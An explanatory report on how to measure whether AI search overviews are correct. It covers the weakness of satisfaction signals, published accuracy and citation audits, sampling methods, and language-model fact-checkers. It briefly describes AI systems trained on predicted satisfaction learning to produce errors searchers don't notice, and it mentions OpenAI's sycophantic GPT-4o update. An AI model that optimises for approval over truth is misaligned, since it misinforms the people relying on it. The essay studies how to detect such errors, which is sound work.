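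Wang and colleagues suggest using predicted satisfaction as a reward for training the systems that write overviews. This would train those systems to score well on a model that has learned not to penalize mistakes the searchers didn't notice.

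## Why a satisfied searcher can hold a wrong answer

A searcher who believes a wrong answer behaves just as she would after a right one, so behavioural signals can reveal only the errors that people notice.

### How noticing limits every signal

Let $d$ be the share of searchers who suspect a problem when the answer is wrong, and $f$ the share who suspect one when it is right. A signal, such as a quick reformulation, occurs at rate $a$ among people who suspect something and at rate $b$ among everyone else. Its rates after wrong and right answers are then

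$$P(\text{signal} \mid \text{wrong}) = da + (1-d)b$$

$$P(\text{signal} \mid \text{right}) = fa + (1-f)b$$

and the difference between them is

$$(d - f)(a - b)$$

Suppose that 10% of searchers are suspicious of a wrong answer and 5% are suspicious of a right one. A signal can then be at most 5 percentage points more common after wrong answers than after right ones, and the gap gets that large only if every suspicious searcher produces the signal and nobody else does. If 60% of suspicious searchers quickly rephrase their query and 10% of the others do, quick reformulations follow 15% of wrong answers and 12.5% of right ones, a gap of 2.5 points.

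The limit also applies to likelihood ratios. A perfect sign of suspicion would follow 5% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, a ratio of 0.5. If 90% of answers are right, seeing this signal lowers the probability that an answer is right to 82%, and not seeing it raises the probability to 90.5%. Combining more behavioural signals can't improve on these figures, because the most a model can learn from behaviour is exactly who was suspicious. (A model that also reads the overview's text, as STaRS does, could do better in principle.)

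More traffic makes small changes in the reformulation rate easier to detect, but it doesn't show what caused them. If an update doubles the share of wrong answers from 10% to 20%, the reformulation rate in this example rises from 12.75% to 13%. A large search engine could detect that quarter-point rise, but a slightly longer overview or a different font might change the rate by more.

$d$ is not necessarily larger than $f$, either. The US Department of Agriculture advises people not to wash raw chicken, which surprises many cooks who have always washed it. An overview that gave this correct advice might arouse more suspicion than one that explained how to wash the chicken, in which case the signals would favour the wrong answer.

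### Errors that coincide with struggle

The formula assumes that right and wrong answers differ only in how many people suspect them. In real logs they also tend to concern different subjects. A hard topic may produce more wrong answers and, quite separately, more visible struggle, as in this invented example:

| | Share of searches | Answers that are wrong | Quick reformulations, whether the answer is right or wrong |
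|---|---|---|---|
| Easy topics | 80% | 5% | 10% |
| Hard topics | 20% | 30% | 30% |

People here rephrase their searches equally often after right and wrong answers on the same topic, so they aren't noticing the errors. Across all searches, however, they quickly rephrase after 22% of wrong answers and 13% of right ones. This is because people rephrase more often on hard topics, which account for 60% of the wrong answers.

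An engineer can use this correlation to find errors. If she checks only answers followed by a quick reformulation, 16% will be wrong, compared with 10% if she checks answers at random. But if she corrected every wrong answer, the reformulation rate would stay at 14%, and an A/B test that used that rate to measure correctness would show no improvement.

To find out whether people notice errors, a researcher has to compare how they behave after a right answer and a wrong answer to the same query.

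### How often inline answers are wrong

This limit matters more when wrong answers are common. Three recent audits suggest that they are much more common than broken weather boxes, although each audit used questions that are harder or narrower than ordinary searches.

The AI startup Oumi tested Google's AI overviews with SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of challenging factual questions with known answers. Its software searched for each question, retried several times if no overview appeared, and compared the overview's text with the known answer. The Indian Express' *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* reports that Oumi did this for 4,326 searches at the request of the New York Times, in October and again in February, and that accuracy rose from 85% to 91% after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

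Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers. The AI systems that checked the answers can also make mistakes. Correcting either problem seems unlikely to raise the figure from 91% to 99%, but each makes small differences in scores hard to trust.

The same article estimates that Google provides tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, which seems too high. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million. This assumes that every search has an overview and that ordinary questions are as hard as SimpleQA's. Xu and colleagues got an overview for only 13.7% of trending queries. At that rate, the figure would be about 7 million wrong answers an hour, which is still a lot.

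In *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) took 12,165 Chinese yes/no questions from search logs and collected overviews from Baidu, Bing and Sogou between January and March 2026. Between 17% and 24% of the overviews gave no clear yes or no. About 74% of the rest were right on each search engine.

A system that always answered "yes" would have been nearly as accurate as the overviews, because "yes" was the correct answer to 69% of the questions. The overviews were right more than 82% of the time when the correct answer was "yes", but less than 60% of the time when it was "no". However, a language model worked out each reference answer from a web passage, so some apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key.

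The third audit, *Does the Citation Matter?* by Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), is about health. The researchers sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark, on three days in September 2026. Google returned an overview for 96.4% of them. Physicians had already written a marking scheme for each question, listing what a good reply should contain and, for many questions, a particular mistake to avoid. The researchers used GPT-4.1 for the marking because their own coders lacked the clinical expertise.

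For 2,065 questions with an overview, the scheme listed specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claims to avoid. The overview made at least one of them for 22.2% of these questions. One listed error was advising blood tests every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. A patient who read that advice would have no obvious reason to doubt it.

Some of the schemes also had a general criterion that the overview contain no factually incorrect information. Of the overviews marked on it, 93.4% passed, but 28% of those that passed made one of the specific mistakes. Part of the discrepancy may come from advice that is harmful but not strictly false. Still, even a capable language model seems to find more errors when it has a list of what to look for, which searchers don't have.

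Of the accuracy points that the overviews lost, 89% were for missing content rather than false statements. Missing content is probably the hardest kind of error to notice, because a reader may recognise a wrong number, but nothing on the page shows her that a warning was left out.

The health audit also gives some support to the idea that hard topics produce more errors. Overviews earned 76.7% of the points for accuracy and completeness on questions with short marking schemes, compared with 28.8% on those with medium schemes and 35.7% on those with long ones. Part of this gap arises because the short schemes relied more on general criteria that overviews usually meet.

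### Whether the sources support the answer

Faithfulness audits ask a different question, and their results vary widely:

| Audit | What the researchers compared | Share supported |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, spring 2026 | Each claim with all the pages the overview cited | 89% of claims |
| Agnoli and colleagues, September 2026 | Each cited statement with the pages cited for it | About 57% of cited statements |
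| Oumi, February 2026 | Each correct answer as a whole with its linked pages | 44% of correct answers |

Xu and colleagues found that 11.0% of 98,020 claims lacked support. Of all the claims, 7.0% did not appear in any page the researchers could read, 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and the sources disagreed about another 1.4%. The researchers could not read the social media pages that some overviews cited. If those pages supported every doubtful claim they might have, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%.

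One of the contradicted claims was that Artemis II, a crewed Moon mission, orbits the Moon, but the cited page described a loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Xu and colleagues point out that someone who reads only the summary can't detect a contradiction like this.

Their result is closer to Oumi's than it looks in the table. Only 41.9% of their overviews had support for every claim, close to Oumi's 44%. A typical overview in their sample made 12 claims, so even a small error rate per claim leaves many overviews with at least one unsupported claim.

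The figure for health questions was lower partly because the questions were longer and more complicated, and partly because the test was stricter. Agnoli and colleagues required support from the pages attached to each statement, while Xu and colleagues accepted it from any page the overview cited. Agnoli and colleagues also found that their software was stricter than human readers. They corrected for this to get 57%, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%.

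None of these figures measures whether an answer is true. In one health example, the overview included an instruction for a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the cited pages contained it. The instruction was therefore unfaithful to its sources, but we would need medical evidence to know whether it was bad advice.

Oumi measured both properties on the same answers, and they moved in opposite directions. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that 37% of correct answers lacked full support in the October test and 56% did in February. Combining these figures with the accuracy rates gives:

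| Share of all answers | October, Gemini 2 | February, Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 54% | 40% |
| Correct but not fully supported | 31% | 51% |
| Wrong | 15% | 9% |

Google's answers had become more accurate, but a searcher who opened the links was less likely to be able to confirm a correct answer.

Agnoli and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.01 between the share of supported statements in an overview and the physicians' accuracy score. Overviews with no citations earned 40.4% of the points for accuracy and completeness, compared with 39.2% for the rest. Errors by the software that checked support would make any real correlation look weaker. For shorter questions, the researchers found a slight correlation of 0.06 between support and the combined score for accuracy and completeness.

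They suggest that the model may write the answer mostly from what it learned in training, and that the citations may come afterwards. Adding citations afterwards would fit Google's own description of the process.

### Do people notice?

An early experiment shows how satisfaction and error can go together. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned people to research and compare products with either an ordinary search engine or a search tool built on a language model. People using the language model finished faster, typed fewer queries and reported greater satisfaction. Their decisions were about as accurate as the other group's when the model's information was reliable, but they tended to rely on that information even when it was wrong.

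In a second experiment, the researchers coloured parts of the answer to warn some participants that the information might be wrong. These participants spotted errors considerably more often and made better decisions. So people could notice the errors, but most needed a reason to look. The models in that study are now old and made more mistakes than current ones. People may be even less likely to notice errors today, because they see fewer of them and so have less reason to expect them.

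Links let a searcher check a generated answer, but adding links and citations can also raise trust in the answer, even when the links are wrong or made up. Li and Aral (2025) found this in a preregistered experiment on a large sample that represented the US population, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*. On average, participants trusted generated results less than traditional ones.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*. Participants asked a chatbot questions and received replies with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. They trusted replies with citations more, even when the citations were random. Participants who opened the citations trusted the replies less, but they chose whether to open them, and people who already had doubts were probably more likely to check.

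In the formula, a citation that reassures everyone equally lowers both $d$ and $f$. If it halves them, from 10% and 5% to 5% and 2.5%, the largest possible gap between right and wrong answers also halves, from 5 points to 2.5. Warnings can fail by making people more suspicious in general. Li and Aral found that highlighting the model's confidence reduced people's trust whether the confidence was high or low. A warning that raises suspicion of right and wrong answers by the same amount doesn't widen the gap.

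*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. But people relied less on wrong answers when the reply came with sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

This result conflicts with the other two less than it seems to. Trust is a feeling about an answer, while reliance is whether someone adopts it. People may also check more when an experiment asks them to answer a question correctly. Pew's browsing data showed that very few people open a cited source on a real results page.

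People who do check may not learn the truth. Liu and colleagues also simulated a searcher who goes down the ordinary results until one gives a clear yes or no. For questions whose correct answer was "no", she got the right answer only 32% to 45% of the time, depending on the search engine. Someone who doubted a false "yes" in the overview and checked the links would probably often find the same "yes" there, and would then stop searching, more confident in the wrong answer than before.

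Sometimes a searcher can see a reason for doubt on the page itself. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) examined 1,508 real queries about baby care and pregnancy. When an overview and a featured snippet appeared on the same page, they were inconsistent with each other in 33% of cases. A parent who read both would know that something was wrong but not which one to believe, so she could doubt a correct overview as easily as a false one.

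None of these experiments gives a value of $d$ for live search. It surely varies between a question about a familiar town and one about a rare drug, so the 10% in the example is only an illustration.

### What satisfaction ratings are associated with

If people could tell when an overview was wrong, their ratings should be lower for wrong overviews. Wang and colleagues came close to testing this when they compared STaRS with existing automatic scores. The table shows how strongly some of those scores correlated with the searchers' own ratings:

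| What the automatic score measures | 1,318 logged queries | 554 laboratory queries |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to sources (four scores) | 0.03 to 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.14 |
| Relevance of the answer to the query (three scores) | 0.23 to 0.32 | 0.12 to 0.29 |
| Coverage of the topic | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Coherence | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Clarity | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Correctness | 0.29 | 0.07 |

With 1,318 queries, a correlation below about 0.05 could easily be due to chance, and three of the four faithfulness scores have correlations below that in the logs.

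The correctness score in the table is harder to interpret because a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judged correctness from only the query and the overview. Wang and colleagues had no verified answers for any of these queries, which is why they left out another correctness measure. The score of 0.29 therefore may not show that searchers can tell right answers from wrong ones, even to some extent.

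The same model also rated coverage, coherence and clarity, and in the logs all four ratings had similar correlations with satisfaction. It may have given high marks for everything to overviews that were well written and on topic, as a hurried teacher might with a neat essay. Suppose that its correctness rating has a correlation of 0.6 with good writing, and that searchers' satisfaction has a correlation of 0.5 with good writing. If the two have no other connection, they will still have a correlation with each other of

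$$0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.30$$

even if satisfaction has nothing to do with whether the answers are true.

The low figure from the laboratory doesn't prove that searchers can't detect errors. Suppose satisfaction has a correlation of 0.3 with truth, but the model's rating is a poor measure of truth and has a correlation of only 0.25 with it. By the same reasoning, the rating and satisfaction would have a correlation of 0.075, about what Wang and colleagues found. We therefore can't tell from either of their figures whether searchers can detect errors.

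A language model used to rate answers may also make the same plausible mistake as the searcher. If the model rates the wrong answer, 145°F, as correct and the searcher accepts it, the correctness rating and the satisfaction score will both be high, and the error will strengthen the correlation between them. Only a comparison with verified answers could reveal the error.

### When errors come to light

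Some searchers eventually discover the error because they know the subject, ask about it repeatedly, or act on the answer and find out that it was wrong.

Experts help most with popular questions. Suppose one reader in 1,000 recognises an error and reports it. Someone will almost certainly report the error if 10,000 people read the overview, but the chance is only about 1% if ten people do. Experts therefore help least with long and unusual questions, which overviews have encouraged people to ask. A physician would have recognised many of the errors in the health audit, but most people who ask those questions are not physicians.

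Everyone knows some subjects well enough to spot a wrong answer, though. A restaurant's owner knows its opening hours, and a resident knows that a local bridge has closed. Anyone can also recognise an absurd answer. This is probably why the odd overviews of May 2024 spread so quickly, while an answer giving the wrong interval between blood tests would not.

Repeated use helps searchers catch wrong answers if they remember the earlier answers or can compare them. Someone who looks up the same tax threshold every spring may notice that the figure shown is lower than last year's when it should be higher. A person who asks many questions in one field may also learn where overviews are unreliable and stop using them there. The effect would appear over months, perhaps as fewer visits, and an engineer would struggle to trace it to particular answers.

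Consequences are the most dependable teacher, but only when they arrive soon and have an obvious cause:

| Query | When the searcher finds out | What the log might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet formula to remove duplicates | Within a minute, when it fails | A new query with the error message |
| Is the pharmacy open on Sunday? | On arrival | A search for another pharmacy, or a complaint |
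| Safe temperature for chicken | Usually never | Nothing, or a later search about stomach cramps |
| How often to test blood on a certain drug | Weeks later, or when a doctor intervenes | Nothing that an engineer could connect to the answer |
| Year in which a treaty was signed | Perhaps never | Nothing |

For the spreadsheet formula, $d$ might be 60% instead of 10%. With the other numbers unchanged, quick reformulations would follow 40% of wrong answers and 12.5% of right ones. That 27.5-point gap is 11 times as large as in the first example, and large enough to be very useful.

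Chicken is different because undercooked meat often makes nobody ill. If it does, the symptoms can take days to appear. By then the search engine has closed the cook's session, and she may blame something else she ate.

Search companies learn of some errors more slowly, through channels such as journalists and courts. In June 2026, Bonk (2026) reported a court ruling of this kind in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*. Few wrong answers will lead to a lawsuit, because someone must discover the error and have enough at stake to sue.

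An engineer who relied on these routes would misjudge the quality of the answers. She would hear about broken formulas and closed pharmacies within hours and could fix them. Complaints would then fall, even if the answers about drugs and chicken were getting worse.

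## Checking correctness in live traffic

A search company can take a random sample of the answers it showed and check whether they were true, without waiting for complaints. This costs far more per search than counting clicks, but the result doesn't depend on whether searchers noticed the mistakes.

### From a logged answer to an error rate

In an A/B test of two versions of an overview, an audit has five steps:

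1. Draw a random sample of answers from each group and save their exact text, because the same query may produce a different answer an hour later.
2. Split each answer into claims that someone can check separately.
3. Check each claim against evidence that doesn't come from the answer or the pages it cites.
4. If the sample deliberately includes more of some topics than others, weight the results to match each topic's share of traffic.
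5. Compare the two groups.

The engineer should sample views of answers, not distinct queries, so that an overview with 10,000 readers counts 10,000 times as much as one with a single reader. She also needs to know how many searches had no overview, because withholding overviews can raise accuracy. After the odd overviews of May 2024, Google restricted them for queries where they weren't proving as helpful. Suppose 1,000 searches produce 400 overviews, 40 of them wrong, and a new version withholds 50 of those overviews, 15 of them wrong. Accuracy rises from 90% to about 93% and fewer people are misinformed, but the model's answers are no better than before.

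Software can split answers into claims, but it misses some facts. Xu and colleagues had two annotators check the 1,379 claims that their software extracted from 100 overviews. Only 24 claims were faulty, but the software had missed 273 facts, about 17% of the total. If it misses a wrong cooking temperature, the audit can pass a dangerous answer. When the answer itself omits a warning, there is no claim to check, so checkers also need a list of what a good answer should contain, like the physicians' marking schemes in the health audit.

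The engineer must then decide what makes a whole answer wrong. If an answer has 12 claims and each independently has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that the answer has no errors is 89%. But under a rule that fails an answer for any false claim, a wrong founding date counts the same as a wrong drug dose. It may be more useful to fail an answer only if the error could change what the searcher believes or does about her question, and to count harmful errors separately.

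For chicken, independent evidence would be the Department of Agriculture's guidance. Checking the overview against the pages it cites would measure its faithfulness to those pages. The checkers shouldn't know which version wrote the answer or how the searcher reacted. They need a "can't tell" option. The engineer should compare how often they use it in each group, because a version can avoid errors by being vague.

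### How many answers to check

For a difference between two correctness rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the standard formula, which Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, use as their starting point, gives the number of answers to check in each group:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Telling 90% correctness from 91% takes about 13,500 answers in each group. An engineer who doesn't know whether correctness will rise or fall can use the variance at 90% for both groups, which gives about 14,100 per group. Checking all 28,200 answers at ten minutes each would take 4,700 hours.

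A smaller audit can easily miss a serious decline. With 1,000 checked answers in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about ±2.6 points, so an audit could find no significant fall in correctness even if correctness had fallen by two points.

The engineer can save a lot of work by running both versions on the same logged queries. Only queries where one version is right and the other is wrong affect the comparison. If the new version fixes 3% of answers and breaks 2%, she needs about 3,900 queries, or 7,800 answers. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) found that pairing was generally more efficient on six machine-translation datasets, but proves that this isn't guaranteed. Replaying queries can't show how searchers would have reacted to the other answer, so measuring satisfaction still requires live groups.

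### Rare errors in risky topics

An error that occurs in one answer in 10,000 would appear only once or twice among 14,100 answers. To detect a doubling of that rate, the engineer would need to check about 235,000 answers in each group. Even if she found no such errors in 14,100 answers, the true rate could be as high as about one in 4,700, or more than 200 errors per million answers.

A random sample also contains few of the answers most likely to cause harm. Only 74 of the 7,583 overviews that Xu and colleagues collected were about health. She can correct this by sampling risky topics more heavily, as in this invented example:

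| | Share of answers | Rate of harmful errors | Errors found in a random sample | Errors found if half the sample is risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky topics | 5% | 1 in 100 | 7 of 705 answers | 71 of 7,050 answers |
| Other topics | 95% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 of 13,395 answers | 1 of 7,050 answers |

The unweighted error rate in the second sample is 0.5%, more than eight times the true rate. Weighting each group by its share of traffic gives

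$$0.05 \times 1\% + 0.95 \times 0.01\% \approx 0.06\%$$

which is right, and the variance of this estimate is about 60% lower than with a random sample of the same size.

Sampling risky topics more heavily makes the estimate of overall correctness less precise. If 90% of answers are correct in both groups of topics, the 14,100 answers give about as precise an estimate as 7,800 random ones, because so few come from the other 95% of traffic. The engineer also has to identify the risky topics in advance. A classifier that labels "chicken safe internal temperature" as a recipe query would put it in the lightly sampled group.

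### Using behaviour to reduce the number of checks

Behaviour can't replace the checked sample, but it can make a small sample more precise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general way to combine a few reliable labels with a large number of cheap predictions, based on older methods from survey sampling. Let $f$ be a prediction of whether an answer is correct, available for all $N$ answers in the log, and let $Y$ be the checker's verdict on $n$ of them. The estimate is

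$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_j) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(X_i) - Y_i\right)$$

The first term is the average prediction for the whole log, and the second is the average error on the checked sample. Suppose a model predicts that 93% of a million answers are correct. For 1,000 answers that people checked, it predicts 92.5%, but the checkers find that 89.5% are correct. The prediction for the sample is three points too high, so the corrected estimate for the whole log is 90%.

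If the checked answers are a random sample, the estimate is unbiased even when the predictions are poor. Better predictions reduce the number of answers that need checking for the same precision. When the log is much larger than the sample and the engineer gives the predictions the best weight, the variance is about $1 - \rho^2$ times what it would be without them, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the predictions and the verdicts.

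The table applies this to the 14,100 answers in each group. The first two rows use invented rates from earlier examples, and all four rows assume that 90% of answers are correct.

| Cheap signal | Correlation with correctness | Saving | Answers to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of who was suspicious (10% after wrong answers, 5% after right ones) | 0.07 | 0.4% | 14,040 |
| Quick reformulation (13.5% after wrong answers, 4.5% after right ones) | 0.12 | 1.4% | 13,900 |
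| Any signal with a correlation of 0.2 | 0.20 | 4% | 13,500 |
| Language model that flags 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones | 0.68 | 46% | 7,600 |

A correlation of 0.2 is therefore optimistic for these behavioural signals, and even that reduces variance by only 4%. Someone's past searching is a much better guide to how much she will search next week than to whether the next answer she reads is true. *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data*, by Deng, Xu and colleagues, reports that the same principle reduced the variance of experiment metrics at Bing by about half.

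This method works even if errors and reformulations are correlated only coincidentally, for example because hard topics lead to more of both. The correction removes any bias, but the engineer should calculate it separately for each version. Otherwise, if a new layout changed how often people reformulate, that could look like a change in correctness.

When two versions are compared on the same queries, the saving depends on how well the predictions track the difference between the versions. Gao and colleagues show that it equals the squared correlation between the predicted and actual differences. A model would save almost nothing if it could predict that medical answers are less reliable than sports answers but not which of two medical answers is better.

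Disagreement among human checkers also limits the saving. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) used the older control-variate method, which rests on the same idea, and cut the cost of evaluating summaries and question answering by only 7% to 13%. When paid workers judged whether answers were correct, their disagreement caused nearly as much variance as real differences between the answers, so even a perfect automatic score could have saved only about half the judgements.

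### Choosing which answers to inspect

User behaviour is more useful for finding errors than for measuring how common they are. In the first invented example, 25% of answers followed by a quick reformulation were wrong, compared with about 9% of the others.

An engineer who starts with the reformulated searches has to be careful if she also wants to estimate the error rate. Suppose she checks 1,000 answers followed by a reformulation and 1,000 that weren't. She finds about 341 errors, or 17%, although the true rate is 10%. Reformulations follow only 5.4% of answers, so the weighted rate is

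$$0.054 \times 25\% + 0.946 \times 9.14\% \approx 10\%$$

This works because every answer had a known chance of being checked. If she had checked only the reformulated searches, she could not have used any weighting to estimate correctness for the rest.

The targeted sample contained 341 errors, compared with about 200 expected in a random sample of the same size. Yet its estimate of the error rate is only as precise as one from about 1,200 random answers. A search company would do better to measure the error rate with a random sample and keep a separate queue of suspicious answers to fix.

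### Language models as fact-checkers

Human checking is expensive, so companies will want language models to do most of it. In *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark on understanding long documents, judging factual consistency with GPT-5.4 cost about 1.6 cents per question. At that price, checking a million answers would cost about $16,000.

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each agreed with the human labels about 91% of the time, with kappas of 0.77 and 0.79. Qwen3.6-Plus reached a kappa of 0.88. The human annotators didn't always agree with each other (Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, was 0.61), so some of the models' apparent mistakes may be debatable cases.

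Other comparisons are less favourable. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) reports that model judges agreed with one human annotator on 80.4% to 90.2% of 102 claims. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the annotator considered supported, which the researchers attribute to a stricter reading of what counts as overstatement. Grok 4.1 Fast agreed least with both annotators in that study. Yet in Xu and colleagues' test, the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast matched the human verdict on 98 of 100 claims, or 95.6% after weighting for how common each verdict was. Part of the gap may arise because Xu and colleagues' annotators judged each claim against the references that the model had matched to it, so they might not have noticed if the model had missed a better one.

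Overall agreement can also hide errors in the count of refuted claims, which an audit of wrong answers depends on. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that turns a language model's knowledge into an encyclopedia, compared a model judge with a human expert. They agreed on 87.9% to 93.9% of the claims labelled supported or lacking enough evidence, but less often on refuted claims. The researchers note that most disagreements cancel out in the totals. But in a sample where the model gave each verdict to 33 claims, the human totals were 37, 24 and 38. If the 24 are the refuted claims, as the lower agreement suggests, the model counted over a third more of them than the human did.

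All these comparisons also test whether models can judge faithfulness, not correctness.

None of these agreement figures measures errors that the models share. Two models that each miss 20% of wrong answers will both miss only 4% if their mistakes are independent, but they could both miss the same 20% if they learned the same errors from similar training data. Their agreement would then make the answers look more reliable than they are. The model that wrote the overview may have learned those errors too. A second model therefore can't replace independent evidence, and people still need to check a random sample that includes answers every model marked correct.

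Using a model as the judge without that human sample can reverse a result. Suppose an old version is wrong 10% of the time and a new one 9%. The judge flags 80% of wrong answers from both versions, but it also flags 5% of the old version's right answers and 6% of the new version's, perhaps because the new ones are worded more boldly. In total it flags 12.5% of the old answers and 12.7% of the new ones, so the better version looks slightly worse. Prediction-powered inference would correct this if people checked enough answers from each version.

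### What search companies have published

Google has published more about how it tests search results in general than about how it checks AI Overviews. Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* gives figures for 2023:

| Type of test | Number |
|---|---|
| Search quality tests with human raters | 719,326 |
| Side-by-side comparisons, in which raters chose between two sets of results | 124,942 |
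| Live experiments | 16,871 |
| Launches | 4,781 |

Google usually starts live experiments with 0.1% of users. Its engineers look at what people click, how many queries they make, how often they abandon them and how long they take to click. Inline answers have made these measures harder to interpret. Experienced engineers and data scientists review all the data before a launch.

Google has about 16,000 external raters, according to its *Search Quality Rater Guidelines*. In September 2025, it added examples of AI Overviews to their instructions, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025). Marie Haynes (2025), a search consultant, notes that the examples concern how well an overview meets the user's needs. One of the overviews slightly meets them and two fail to. Google told Search Engine Land that the update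 didn't change its guidance (*Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*, 2025). A rater who knows that an overview is false would presumably give it a low score, but one who doesn't look up the facts may miss the same errors as a searcher.

In November 2025, Google also showed some people two AI Mode responses and asked which they preferred, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tests A New Version Of AI Mode* (2025). Like the votes in *Search Arena*, their choices don't show which response was more accurate.

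In its 2025 account of AI Overviews, Google describes a detailed review of factuality, length, format and clarity, as well as adversarial testing, in which people try to provoke bad answers. It also sets a higher bar for supporting information on topics such as health and money. Google reports "major gains" in factuality since the first trial but gives no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how large those gains were.

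Hwang and colleagues write that Microsoft's judges decide whether a search succeeded, and mention no separate check of whether the answers were true.

None of these accounts of Google's and Microsoft's testing specifies how many inline answers people fact-check, what evidence the fact-checkers use, or how large a drop in correctness would stop a launch. The companies may have good answers to all three questions, but readers can't judge the process without knowing them.

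### When satisfaction rises and correctness falls

Suppose a new version of an overview is clearly more popular, but the audit suggests that it is less often correct. The company should have decided in advance how large a fall it would accept, before anyone knew how much users liked the new version. With a limit of one percentage point and 14,100 checked answers in each group, the margin of error is about 0.7 points, and a workable rule might be:

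| Measured change in correctness | 95% confidence interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 points | −0.9 to +0.5 | Release it |
| −0.6 points | −1.3 to +0.1 | Keep the test small and check more answers |
| −2.0 points | −2.7 to −1.3 | Don't release it, however much satisfaction rose |

Each risky topic needs its own limit on harmful errors. If errors exceed the limit for drugs, the company can withhold overviews for drug queries and release the new version for other queries.

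Under the rule, higher satisfaction can't make up for a large fall in correctness, because the errors may have caused some of the satisfaction. People can be more pleased with a wrong number stated confidently than with a correct answer that includes qualifications.

But a limit on how much correctness can fall in each release still allows a slow decline. Ten releases that each lose half a percentage point would all pass if the company checked enough answers, and together they would lower correctness from 90% to 85%. A fixed floor, such as a minimum of 90% correct, would prevent this. It would also be harder to dismiss when a release awaiting launch is popular, as OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update was.

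There are good arguments against setting one accuracy floor for every query. A company could meet it by withholding answers to hard questions or making those answers vague, even when people need help most. A floor also doesn't account for what searchers would have read instead. If overviews on some subject are right 85% of the time and the top website is right 75%, removing the overviews leaves more people misinformed. A 90% floor is also far too low for drug doses but may be too strict for film trivia.

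Separate floors for different topics would answer some of these objections. For drug doses, the floor should be high enough that the company shows no overview unless it can demonstrate that the answers are safe. For film trivia, it could accept a few more errors if people find the answers much more useful. In both cases, the company should check a sample of the websites people would otherwise have read, using the same checkers and evidence, to learn whether removing the overview would help.
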